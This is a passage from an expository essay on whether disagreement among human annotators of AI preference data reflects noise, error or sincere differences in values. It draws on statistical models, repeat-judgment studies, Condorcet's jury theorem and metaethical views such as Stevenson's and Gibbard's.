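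They also say that that model can match all of these win rates if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses look as though they were drawn independently from two separate pools. Suppose A makes up 30% of the winning pool and 10% of the losing pool, while B makes up 20% of each. A beats B with probability proportional to 0.3 × 0.2 and loses with probability proportional to 0.2 × 0.1, so it wins 75% of their comparisons. A's score is ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 and B's is ln(0.2/0.2) = 0, and the logistic function of 1.10 is also 75%. The condition concerns the responses, not who judged them. It is likely to fail if, for example, developers make each winning response by editing the losing one.

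When the condition fails, training still finds the Bradley–Terry scores whose predicted win rates come closest to the real ones, giving more weight to the pairs that annotators compared most often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was right and 6.6 points when it was wrong. The scores settled on the same values in both cases. More data made the scores more precise, but they still did not fully describe the choices.

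A win rate determines only the ratio of value to noise, so even a perfectly known win rate leaves the size of the utilities unknown. The problem is worse when the noise varies between prompts, as it does in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), because a gap of 0.85 on one prompt may represent a much larger difference in value than the same gap on another. Asking the same person again doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of how often that person chooses A, and so of the ratio.

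Asking whether one response is better than another by a given margin could separate noise from lasting disagreement. Suppose 70% of answers say that A is better than B, and 50% say that it is better by at least one unit. If the gap is g and the noise scale is q, the log-odds are g/q = 0.85 for the first question and (g − 1)/q = 0 for the second, so g is 1 and q is 1.18. Khorasani and colleagues proved more generally that known margins determine the noise scale unless adding a constant to each response's utility could explain them all. A single comparison between two responses is therefore never enough to determine it.

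The margins have to be known in units of utility, but labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" don't provide those units. As with any rating scale, one annotator's "slightly" may be another's "much". Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that their training method recovers the real noise. Most prompts in their data also had only one pair of responses.

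### When the assumptions fail

The τ/2 formula works only if the second answer is independent of the first, and it isn't if people remember what they said. Suppose half the wavering group remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent. The self-disagreement rate falls from 42% to 21%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.42 for a group with no persistent disagreement. A mood that lasts through both rounds has a similar effect. Scattering the repeats through a long form, as Thurstone did, makes remembering less likely but doesn't help with moods.

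Waiting longer causes the opposite problem. Suppose that over a year, 6 of the 70 people in the split group who preferred A come to prefer B, and 6 of the other 30 come to prefer A. Everyone is certain on both occasions, but 12% of the answers have changed and the estimated τ drops from 0.84 to 0.60. The formula would count 12 sincere changes of mind as noise. There is probably no ideal interval, so it would be better to try several and report each result with its interval, so that "persistent" means "persistent over a week" or "persistent over a year".

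One failure of the model is easy to detect. A variance can't be negative, so the model implies that people never disagree with themselves more often than with each other. If they seem to in a sample large enough to rule out chance, one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

Guessers may also favour one option. If they pick A with probability λ, the share choosing A depends on μ + (2λ − 1)α, not just μ. Suppose A always appears first and the 60 guessers pick the first item 60% of the time. A's share rises from 70% to 76%, although nobody's preferences have changed. If we don't know the size of the bias, we can't recover even μ from forced choices.

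Repeating a comparison can mislead when someone guesses by always picking the first item. If A is shown first both times, the guesser can't be distinguished from someone who firmly prefers A. If the order is reversed for the second round, the guesser changes answers every time. Randomizing the order separately for each round solves the problem for this kind of bias, because the guesser's choices then behave like the coin tosses that the model assumes.

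A stable misunderstanding is harder to deal with, because it adds to τ just as a difference in values does. Suppose the instructions ask for the better summary, and 30 people take this to mean the shorter one. They will choose the shorter one again next week, and τ will be 0.84. Repeating the question shows whether an answer is stable, but not whether it is right. Unstable answers aren't necessarily wrong either, since someone torn between a kind reply and a frank one may change their mind without misjudging anything. To detect misunderstandings, a developer could clarify the instructions before asking again. People who had misread the question would then tend to change their answers, while people who really preferred the shorter summary would have no reason to.

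## How much annotator disagreement is error?

Annotators sometimes vote against the majority by mistake, because they misread a response, hit the wrong button or overlooked an invented fact. They may also do so because they like short answers, which is not obviously an error. A dataset records both kinds of vote the same way. Researchers have tried several ways of separating them, and how much disagreement appears to be error varies greatly with the method.

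### Sorting disagreements by cause

Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements about AI responses in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, another public dataset, in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

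Four annotators can disagree this often even if they have the same tastes. Suppose they all preferred the same response in every pair, but each independently picked the wrong one 12% of the time. Ignoring ties, they would not all agree on 40% of pairs. The 39% is therefore compatible with the view that disagreement is noise, and any argument against that view has to be based on why the annotators disagreed.

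Zhang and colleagues worked out a list of ten causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
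| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues argue against treating the disagreements as noise, since factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of them.

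The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the AI's responses, such as invented facts or broken output. An annotator who missed an invented fact made a mistake, but one who noticed it and still found the response more useful may not have made one. The 14% and 24% also leave out careless clicks on pairs where both responses were accurate, so they don't measure annotator error.

The causes are the researchers' own interpretations. Three of them independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.59 and 0.58 for choosing exactly the same set of causes, and 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for overlapping sets. That is respectable for a difficult task, but it shows only that readers find similar explanations plausible. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better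 gift were 356 and 53 words long. Length is an obvious reason to disagree, but a tired annotator who clicked at random would have produced a disagreement that looked the same.

The taxonomy also covers only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Responses often differ in length when annotators agree too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to length. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so some of the apparent differences in taste might have disappeared if the same people had judged the pairs again a week later.

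The same researchers found that reward models score contested pairs much like agreed ones, and this finding doesn't depend on the taxonomy. They trained one model on HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a favourite, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions.

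A small gap in reward did not reliably indicate that annotators disagreed, whether from taste or carelessness. Given one strongly divided pair and one agreed pair, the Bradley–Terry models had the smaller gap on the divided pair only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A language model acting as judge chose a winner about as often when annotators diverged as when they agreed (74% and 73% of pairs on MultiPref). The researchers' best alternative models, which predict a spread of opinion for each response as well as an average, identified the divided pair 58% to 65% of the time.

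### Asking annotators to explain themselves

Researchers in natural language processing had argued about disagreement for years before reward models became common. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, and argued that datasets should keep them. The term excludes mistakes caused by inattention, so anyone who uses it needs a way to tell those mistakes from plausible differences.

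Much of the work on this question concerns natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a passage and decide whether a second statement is true, false, or could be either. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) introduced LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 items, each labelled by at least ten people who also explained their choices. Annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but 83% of the time they chose only one. Most of the variation therefore came from people who were each fairly clear about their answer.

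Twelve of the items were meant to catch careless annotators, since all five original annotators had given them the same label. In one, the passage says that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the statement is that thousands of people come to see them. The original annotators all said the statement could be either true or false, but in LiveNLI about a quarter of the weight went to other labels. One annotator reasoned that museums generally attract many people, so the statement was probably true. That is a legitimate reading of an instruction to say what is "most likely", but the planned check would have excluded this annotator for inattention.

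Explanations can also be used to check outsiders' guesses about why annotators disagree. Linguists had earlier classified the reasons for disagreement on most of these items without consulting any annotators. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) compares that classification with one based on the annotators' explanations and finds an agreement of only 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Zhang and colleagues' causes may be more obvious than the linguists' were, but the low agreement is a good reason not to assume that they reflect what the annotators were thinking. In about 13% of the dataset, annotators gave the same label for different reasons, so unanimous labels can also hide differences in reasoning.

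In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence in support of each label. An explanation can make a bad label sound reasonable, so at least a month later the annotators read everyone's anonymised explanations, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had proposed it rejected their own explanation.

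For example, one passage says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement to be judged is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the statement false because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On rereading, the same annotator rejected that explanation, presumably because a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. The label was therefore an error by the study's definition, although two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense.

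How much error there was depends on what we count. The annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels the items had received, 129 (15%) lost the support of everyone who had proposed them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items (38%). That count must include items where one annotator rejected their own explanation but the label survived because of someone else's.

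Removing the labels that annotators took back raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. But after the annotators had corrected themselves, items still had 1.5 labels on average, down from about 1.8. So the annotators had made many errors, but much of their disagreement wasn't error by their own standards.

Those percentages don't carry over to other datasets, because the researchers sampled only from items that had divided earlier annotators. The annotators also read each other's arguments before judging their own, so someone who changed their mind may have noticed a mistake or given in to the group. The method is also slow, with each annotator spending about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Still, it is probably the best of these designs for identifying particular errors, because it doesn't treat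 the majority as correct.

### Looking for patterns between groups

If disagreement came only from individual carelessness, groups of annotators from different countries should agree with each other about as often as random groups do. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) tests this with annotators from several English-speaking countries. It compares how often countries agreed on whether a post was hateful with how often random groups agreed when the same annotators were shuffled 100,000 times. Pairs of countries agreed on 79% of labels on average, 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

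This is good evidence of systematic differences, and the researchers got it without asking anyone the same question twice. It doesn't show that the differences are about values, since people in one country may not know another country's slurs.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses group membership to separate sincere dissent from noise automatically. Older models, such as those using the reliability weights described earlier, assume one correct answer for each item, whereas NUTMEG assumes one for each subgroup on each item. It also assumes that annotators give their subgroup's label unless they are "spamming", which means any departure from that label, deliberate or not. The model estimates the subgroups' labels and each annotator's spamming rate together.

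NUTMEG was tested on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority subgroup, and five labels for each item. Older models recovered the majority's labels well but did worse on the minority's as the two subgroups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered both. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older model. A developer using that older model could easily conclude that careful minority annotators were unreliable.

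However, the simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes. The model still treats disagreement as noise, but within each subgroup instead of across the whole population. If two women of the same age and background disagree about a joke, it has to treat at least one of their labels as spam. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that this would happen often. In one study of hate speech, gender, age, education and sexual orientation were each poor predictors of disagreement. In another, knowing how much people used social media and whether they thought toxic content was a problem helped a lot. Subgroups based on the usual demographic questions would miss both of these factors.

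Fleisig and colleagues also point out that researchers will keep using agreement to measure quality until they have another way to catch careless annotators. One suggestion they mention is to include a few items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. This is sensible, but the museum example shows that such items are harder to find than one might expect.

### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question is the only one of these designs that directly measures persistent disagreement, but it is rarely done. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

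They then had 16 people label 50 items from each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these items. The tasks were spotting offensive language, natural language inference, deciding whether an expression such as "it" refers to anything, and judging whether a text was positive, negative or neither. Two people gave the same label 66.7% of the time on average, and one person repeated their own label only 74.2% of the time.

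Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, got similar figures for hate speech. They asked 22 people who spoke German and English to label 96 texts twice, at least two weeks apart. On average, two annotators agreed on 64.2% of labels, and an annotator repeated their own label 74.5% of the time. Individual rates of repetition ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Labelling at random would give about 50%, so the annotator who scored 20% probably mixed up the two options in one of the rounds. Leaving that person out would raise the average to about 77%, which is still low.

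In a larger study of moral judgment, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second of two experiments, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and saw six of the pairs twice in each session, with the patients and their details in varying order. For the three easy pairs, over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and people almost never changed their minds. In the most divisive pair, one patient would gain 20 years of life, and the other would gain only 10 but had an elderly dependant and had waited longer. Answers to that pair split 53% to 47%, yet the average participant gave their own usual answer 86% of the time.

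That 86% isn't directly comparable with the figures from the language tasks. Someone who gives their usual answer with probability p gives different answers when asked twice with probability 2p(1 − p). Allowing for the spread between participants that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time, and answers from two people about 50% of the time.

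| Judgment | One person's answers differ | Two people's answers differ | Persistent share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 26% | 32% | 19% |
| Positive or negative text | 31% | 36% | 15% |
| Natural language inference | 27% | 41% | 34% |
| Whether an expression refers | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Hate speech | 26% | 36% | 29% |
| The most divisive kidney pair | about 20% | 50% | about 60% |

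(The last column is the gap between the two rates, divided by how often two people disagree.)

For the five language tasks, most of the disagreement between two annotators would remain if the same person labelled each item twice. This is the best evidence for the view that disagreement is noise, and it counts against the assumption that split labels on offensive language mainly reflect different values. In the 16-person study, the task with the largest persistent share was natural language inference, which is usually considered fairly objective. With so few annotators, I rely only on the broad pattern, not on the ranking of tasks.

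In the kidney judgments, by contrast, people disagreed with each other far more than with their own earlier choices, which suggests that most of the disagreement was not error. Misclicks can't explain much of the remaining inconsistency, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. But seeing the same pair up to twenty times in two weeks may have helped people settle on a rule, or remember the one they had used, which would make the persistent share of disagreement look too large.

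Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly balanced. The researchers also fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's other choices. People were less consistent on pairs where their own model put the two patients close together, as Thurstone's account of a single observer would predict. Only these 404 of the 1,410 participants kept coming back and passed the attention checks, so ordinary annotators may well be less consistent.

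### Two small studies of AI responses

Labelling hate speech and allocating kidneys are not much like choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Two studies from 2026 come closer to that task, and their findings seem at first to contradict each other.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant and the other didn't. Ten participants judged some of their pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They kept to their original choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

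The 59% repeat rate is somewhat further above chance than it looks. Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, and switching to that option counted as a failure to repeat the preference. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. People answering at random with that many ties would repeat a preference only about 41% of the time. The difference between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance in a sample this size. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to test their models.

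*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5. Each person rated three pairs again in the same session, with the responses swapped. For similarity of meaning, 19 of the 24 repeated ratings matched the originals, and none differed by more than one point. Agreement between people was low, at 0.329 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The raters seem to have been individually consistent but to have judged similarity differently from one another.

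Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Qiu and colleagues repeated a pair after as few as 12 other items, when people might still remember their first rating, while the ChatGPT users waited three days. Abercrombie and colleagues review other research in which consistency fell as the interval grew. Rating the similarity of two texts is also a different task from choosing which one you would rather receive.

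The two studies also count changes differently. A rating that moves one point on the similarity scale still counts as close, but a one-point move on the preference scale, from "slightly better" to "about the same", removes the preference. If ratings within one point count as agreement, Qiu and colleagues' annotators also agreed with each other fairly well, since 82% of their ratings for meaning were that close. None of the 24 repeats moved more than one point, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of about 12% for such moves. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others may therefore be much smaller than it first appears.

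We can't calculate a persistent share from the ChatGPT study. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so no two people judged the same pair, and there is no rate of disagreement between people to compare with the 32% of preferences that didn't repeat. Qiu and colleagues have both repeat judgements and judgements of the same items by different people, but these are ratings of similarity, not preferences. Zhang and colleagues have several people's preferences on each of thousands of pairs, but no repeat judgements.

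### Why inconsistency is not the same as error

Even a large study in which several annotators judged each pair more than once would measure how often they keep their answers, not how often they are wrong, because an annotator can repeat a mistake or sincerely change their mind.

Keswani and colleagues found signs that people changed their answers in different ways. Some seemed to simplify their decisions over time, taking fewer facts about the patients into account, while others seemed to vary at random. Somebody who stops counting a patient's past crimes may have decided on reflection that they shouldn't matter, or may just be bored. The choices look much the same in both cases, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that they are a poor guide to why people change their minds. Averaging the early and late answers is reasonable if the variation is random, but makes little sense if someone has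 changed their view for a good reason.

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes inconsistency that follows a pattern. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "exchange", then repeated the task twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert had invented the scheme, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. The segments began in much the same places each time, but agreement on their functions was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 1 is again perfect and 0 is chance. In two of the myths, the expert tended to go through much the same functions in each reading but start them one step earlier or later. A single reader is little evidence about people in general. But a model that treated each changed label as an independent error would not capture this pattern, and it isn't clear which of the three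 readings should count as the mistake.

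## What would make a dissenting judgment an error?

We couldn't say which of the expert's readings of the Sumerian myths was mistaken, because nothing outside the readings determined which was right. An error is a departure from what a judgment or measurement should match. If a bathroom scale shows 72 kilograms for a person who weighs 70, the extra 2 kilograms are an error, because the reading should match the person's weight. Anyone who says that 30 people out of 100 made an error by choosing response B needs to explain what their choices should have matched.

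### Four possible targets

One possibility is that a dissenting judgment is an error because it conflicts with a moral fact. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. If it is a fact that response A is better, all 30 choices for B are errors, however sincere, and if B is better, all 70 choices for A are errors. If the two are equally good, everybody who called one of them better was wrong. So if there is such a fact, somebody in a divided group is wrong, but we can't tell who without knowing the fact.

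Another standard is the judge's own settled attitude, meaning what they would choose after noticing everything that matters to them. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) imagines a man who thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A photograph might change his mind. An annotator who cares most about accuracy may choose the longer of two medical answers without noticing that it gives the wrong dose. That choice is an error by the annotator's own standard, even if most other annotators made it too and even if this one would make it again next week. The annotators in the VARIERR study found errors of roughly this kind when they rejected their own explanations. But if everyone in a divided group would stand by their choice after a careful second look, neither side has made an error by this standard.

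A judgment can also be an error because it departs from written instructions. If the guidelines say to prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers, an annotator who picks the longer one has made an error, even if the longer one is better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this use of annotators "extension", because they extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. A designer who disagrees with an annotator's choice can overrule it. Coyne puts OpenAI's InstructGPT in this category because its developers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences.

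Yet the InstructGPT annotators were also told to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that someone reading this couldn't tell whether to apply company policy, their own sense of the words or the standards of their community. Two annotators could then disagree even though each had correctly applied the standard they thought they should use. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

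The last candidate, the group's average, can't by itself make a judgment an error, because it is calculated from the same judgments it would be used to correct. Suppose 50 more people join our 100 and all prefer B, so the vote changes from 70–30 for A to 80–70 for B. If departing from the majority were an error, the 70 people who preferred A would become mistaken when the others joined, although neither response had changed. Averaging several readings from a bathroom scale makes sense because the person has a weight that doesn't depend on the readings. Thurstone said that his students' average view of a crime might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

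The average judgment can be the correct answer if the question is about the average. Someone who says that most people in their country wouldn't find a joke offensive is wrong if most people would. Their mistake is about what other people think, and they could avoid it while still disagreeing completely with those people about the joke.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, because different questions about the same response have different targets.

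| Question | What settles it, in Coyne's view |
|---|---|
| Is the chatbot right about a medication dose? | The facts |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | The community's standards |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Mainly the developer's preference |
| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | A representative group of people |

An annotator who overlooks a wrong dose has made a mistake about medicine, while one who prefers an excited tone has at most departed from the developer's house style. If annotators only say which response is better overall, the developer can't tell these two cases apart.

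### When is a majority evidence?

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the best argument for treating dissent as error. He supposed that voting is meant to find the best decision for society, and that voters sometimes misjudge what that is (Young, 1988, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*). On this view, each vote is evidence about the best decision, and a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members.

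Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 makes this precise for two options. It assumes that one option is correct, that every voter has the same chance of choosing it, that this chance is above 50%, and that the voters' errors are independent. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

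For 101 voters, we add up the probabilities of 51, 52 and so on up to 101 correct votes:

P(correct majority) = sum from k = 51 to 101 of C(101, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so a wrong majority requires a result about two standard deviations below the average. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1.

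If each voter is right only 40% of the time, however, the 98% becomes 2%, and adding voters makes the group worse.

Suppose the vote is 60 to 41 and both options seemed equally likely to be right beforehand. If voters are right 60% of the time, each vote for an option multiplies its odds of being right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The majority is ahead by 19 votes, so the odds that it is right are 1.5^19, or about 2,200 to 1. If voters are right only 40% of the time, the same vote gives odds of about 2,200 to 1 that the minority is right. We can't tell from the count how accurate the voters are. The reliability weights described earlier had the same problem.

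The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that their votes are still correlated if they have seen the same evidence or share the same concepts and background. Suppose 80% of questions are straightforward, and each voter gets these right 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because the wrong answer is better written, and each voter gets these right only 20% of the time. Overall, each voter is still right 60% of the time. But a majority of 101 voters is almost always right about the straightforward questions and almost always wrong about the misleading ones, so it is right about 80% of the time, not the 98% expected if votes were independent, and adding more voters doesn't help. The misleading questions also produce bigger majorities,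 typically 80% to 20% for the wrong answer, compared with 70% to 30% for the right answer on the straightforward ones.

This example also illustrates a dilemma that Dietrich (2008) found in the theorem. Voters are right more often than not across all the questions, but their errors aren't independent. The errors are independent within each kind of question, but voters are usually wrong about one kind. Dietrich argues that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions at once.

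Moral realism is not enough to justify the noise reading. It implies that there is a right answer, but the noise reading also requires judges' errors to be independent and unbiased. If most judges share a prejudice, a single-utility model includes the prejudice in its estimated utilities and treats departures from it as noise, so the judges it treats as noisiest may be the ones who are right.

Realism isn't necessary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jury theorems need only some fact about correctness that doesn't depend on who votes or how the votes are combined. Moral standards that a society created before the vote would be enough.

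### Which rule finds the right answer?

With more than two options, even people who agree that voting should find the truth may disagree about how to count the votes. Condorcet thought that an option that beats every other by a majority is the most likely to be best. Young shows that this isn't always true, and that the Borda rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate.

In the earlier three-response example, six of ten voters rank the options A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals, but B has the higher Borda score. Suppose every voter has the same chance of ordering any given pair correctly, and all six possible rankings were equally likely beforehand to be the true one. If that chance is 60%, A has a 61% probability of being the best option and B has 38%. If it is 52%, B leads by 42% to 39%. The lead changes at about 55%. So defending a reward model's Borda ranking in this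 case as the best estimate of the truth requires assuming that the annotators do little better than chance.

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) asked which voting rules can be justified as the best guess at a correct outcome, given some pattern of voter errors. Only some of the common rules qualify if voters' errors are independent, but every rule qualifies without that restriction. For any rule, we can assume that whenever A is the correct outcome, the votes form a combination for which the rule picks A, and likewise for the other outcomes. The rule is then always right. A developer who can choose the error model freely can therefore present any method of combining votes as a way of finding the truth.

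Votes can also settle a conflict of interests. If 60 residents want a tennis court in the park and 41 want a pond, nobody needs to have misperceived anything. The vote decides what to build. Coyne calls this role "authority" and says that people who have it can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. The losers may still have a reason to accept the result, especially if they vote on many different issues and can expect to win some. But annotators who like detailed answers may be outvoted on one prompt after another.

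### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished these cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains, two people disagree in belief if their beliefs can't both be true, and in attitude if their attitudes can't both be satisfied. Stevenson's example of the second is a couple who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other somewhere quiet. They may know exactly what each restaurant is like and still disagree about where to go.

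Moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. Stevenson describes a union that wants higher wages and a company that opposes them. They may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company can afford. But even if they agreed on every fact, the union might still favour the increase and the company might still oppose it. Stevenson thought this remaining disagreement in attitude made the dispute a moral one.

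When people disagree in belief, at least one of them is wrong, but when they disagree in attitude, it follows only that somebody won't get what they want. If two annotators disagree about whether a program runs, one of them has made a mistake. If both know it runs but only one wants a long explanation with it, there may be no mistake. Developers could roughly estimate how much of the disagreement is in belief by showing annotators the relevant facts and asking them again. Stevenson also distinguished disagreement in attitude from disagreement about attitudes. An argument over whether most users like long explanations is about attitudes, so it is a disagreement in belief.

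Stevenson was mainly interested in disputes in which at least one person wants to change the other's mind, but annotators usually never meet. The philosopher Michael Ridge contrasts Stevenson's account with a simpler one, on which two people disagree if their attitudes can't both be satisfied, even if neither knows that the other exists. On this account, whether annotators disagree depends on what they want. If one wants short answers to their own questions and another wants long answers to theirs, a chatbot could satisfy both, but it couldn't if each wanted it to answer everybody in their preferred way. The annotators could make the same pair of choices in either case.

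A realist can object that attitudes may be mistaken too. Someone who knows all the facts about torture and enjoys watching it seems mistaken, and it is strange to describe this as a difference in attitudes. Philosophers who followed Stevenson took this objection seriously.

### How can an expressivist call anyone mistaken?

Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans, and they don't start by assuming that these judgments describe moral facts. The philosopher Simon Blackburn coined the term "quasi-realism" for the view that expressivists can still explain and accept most of what realists say, including that some moral judgments are true and others mistaken.

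Allan Gibbard developed a version of this view based on planning. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard, 2006), thinking an act is wrong roughly means thinking that it warrants resentment from other people and guilt in the person who did it. Judging that a feeling is warranted is much like planning to have it. Gibbard argues that a full scientific account of someone who decides to help a stranger would include their belief that they ought to help, but not any fact that the belief was right. A table of annotators' choices is a small part of such an account, so by his argument it wouldn't include any fact about which choices were right.

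For an expressivist, "A is better" doesn't just mean "I prefer A". In *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, Gibbard (2009) gives the example of someone who says "I must go." This can't mean that they plan to go, because a listener could agree that they plan to go and deny that they must. Likewise, "A is better" can't mean that most annotators prefer A, because we can accept that 70% of them do and still deny that A is better.

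Gibbard's main example comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the ethics of a Hopi community in the 1940s. Young men there had played a game in which they buried a chicken up to its neck and tried to pull it out while riding past on horseback. They believed that the chicken felt pain just as people do, but saw nothing wrong with the game. The facts were more complicated, so Gibbard treats "Brandt's Hopi" as hypothetical people who fit this description. He says they are mistaken, and that the game is wrong because it hurts the chicken, not because anyone disapproves of it.

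Gibbard takes a moral stand when he calls these Hopi mistaken. On the planning account, he is planning to give weight to animal pain in every situation, including the imaginary one of being a Hopi who doesn't care about it. He isn't reporting his feelings or what most people think, and his argument would be just as strong if nearly everyone else enjoyed the game. The frequencies of people's choices can't supply this stand, because someone who knows all of them still has to decide whether the chicken's pain matters.

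Gibbard admits that this is uncomfortable. If two doctors with good credentials regard each other as fools and would give different diagnoses, a patient has no reason to trust whichever one they happened to see. Nothing disqualifies Brandt's Hopi as moral judges except the question in dispute, so it is unclear why Gibbard should trust his own judgment over theirs. He replies that people must eventually rely on their own judgment, as long as they use it carefully. For instance, he wouldn't trust a moral judgment that would change if he thought vividly and repeatedly about the facts.

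Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this kind of answer has a limit. A quasi-realist can explain many moral errors as views that a person would give up if their thinking improved, but Egan thinks this explanation fails for fundamental errors. This is a serious problem if we want to say that our own deepest convictions could be wrong even though no improvement in our thinking would change them, but it seems less of a problem if we want to say that somebody else is wrong.

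Even if Gibbard is right about the game, the answers Brandt's Hopi give are not noise. The Hopi agree with each other and would give the same answer tomorrow. Gibbard might try to change their minds by argument or, if that failed, by what he calls "impassioned preaching". Averaging more of their answers would only confirm what they think.

### Can both sides be right?

Many people would say that neither side has to be wrong in a disagreement about taste. Kölbel calls this a faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. After looking at plenty of photographs, Bob could still think Grace Kelly was prettier than someone else, and his friend Paul could still think she wasn't, though neither seems to have anything left to learn.

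A short argument appears to prove that this is impossible.

1. Bob believes that Kelly was prettier, and Paul believes that she wasn't.
2. If she was, Paul believes something untrue.
3. If she wasn't, Bob believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue, so one of them has made a mistake.

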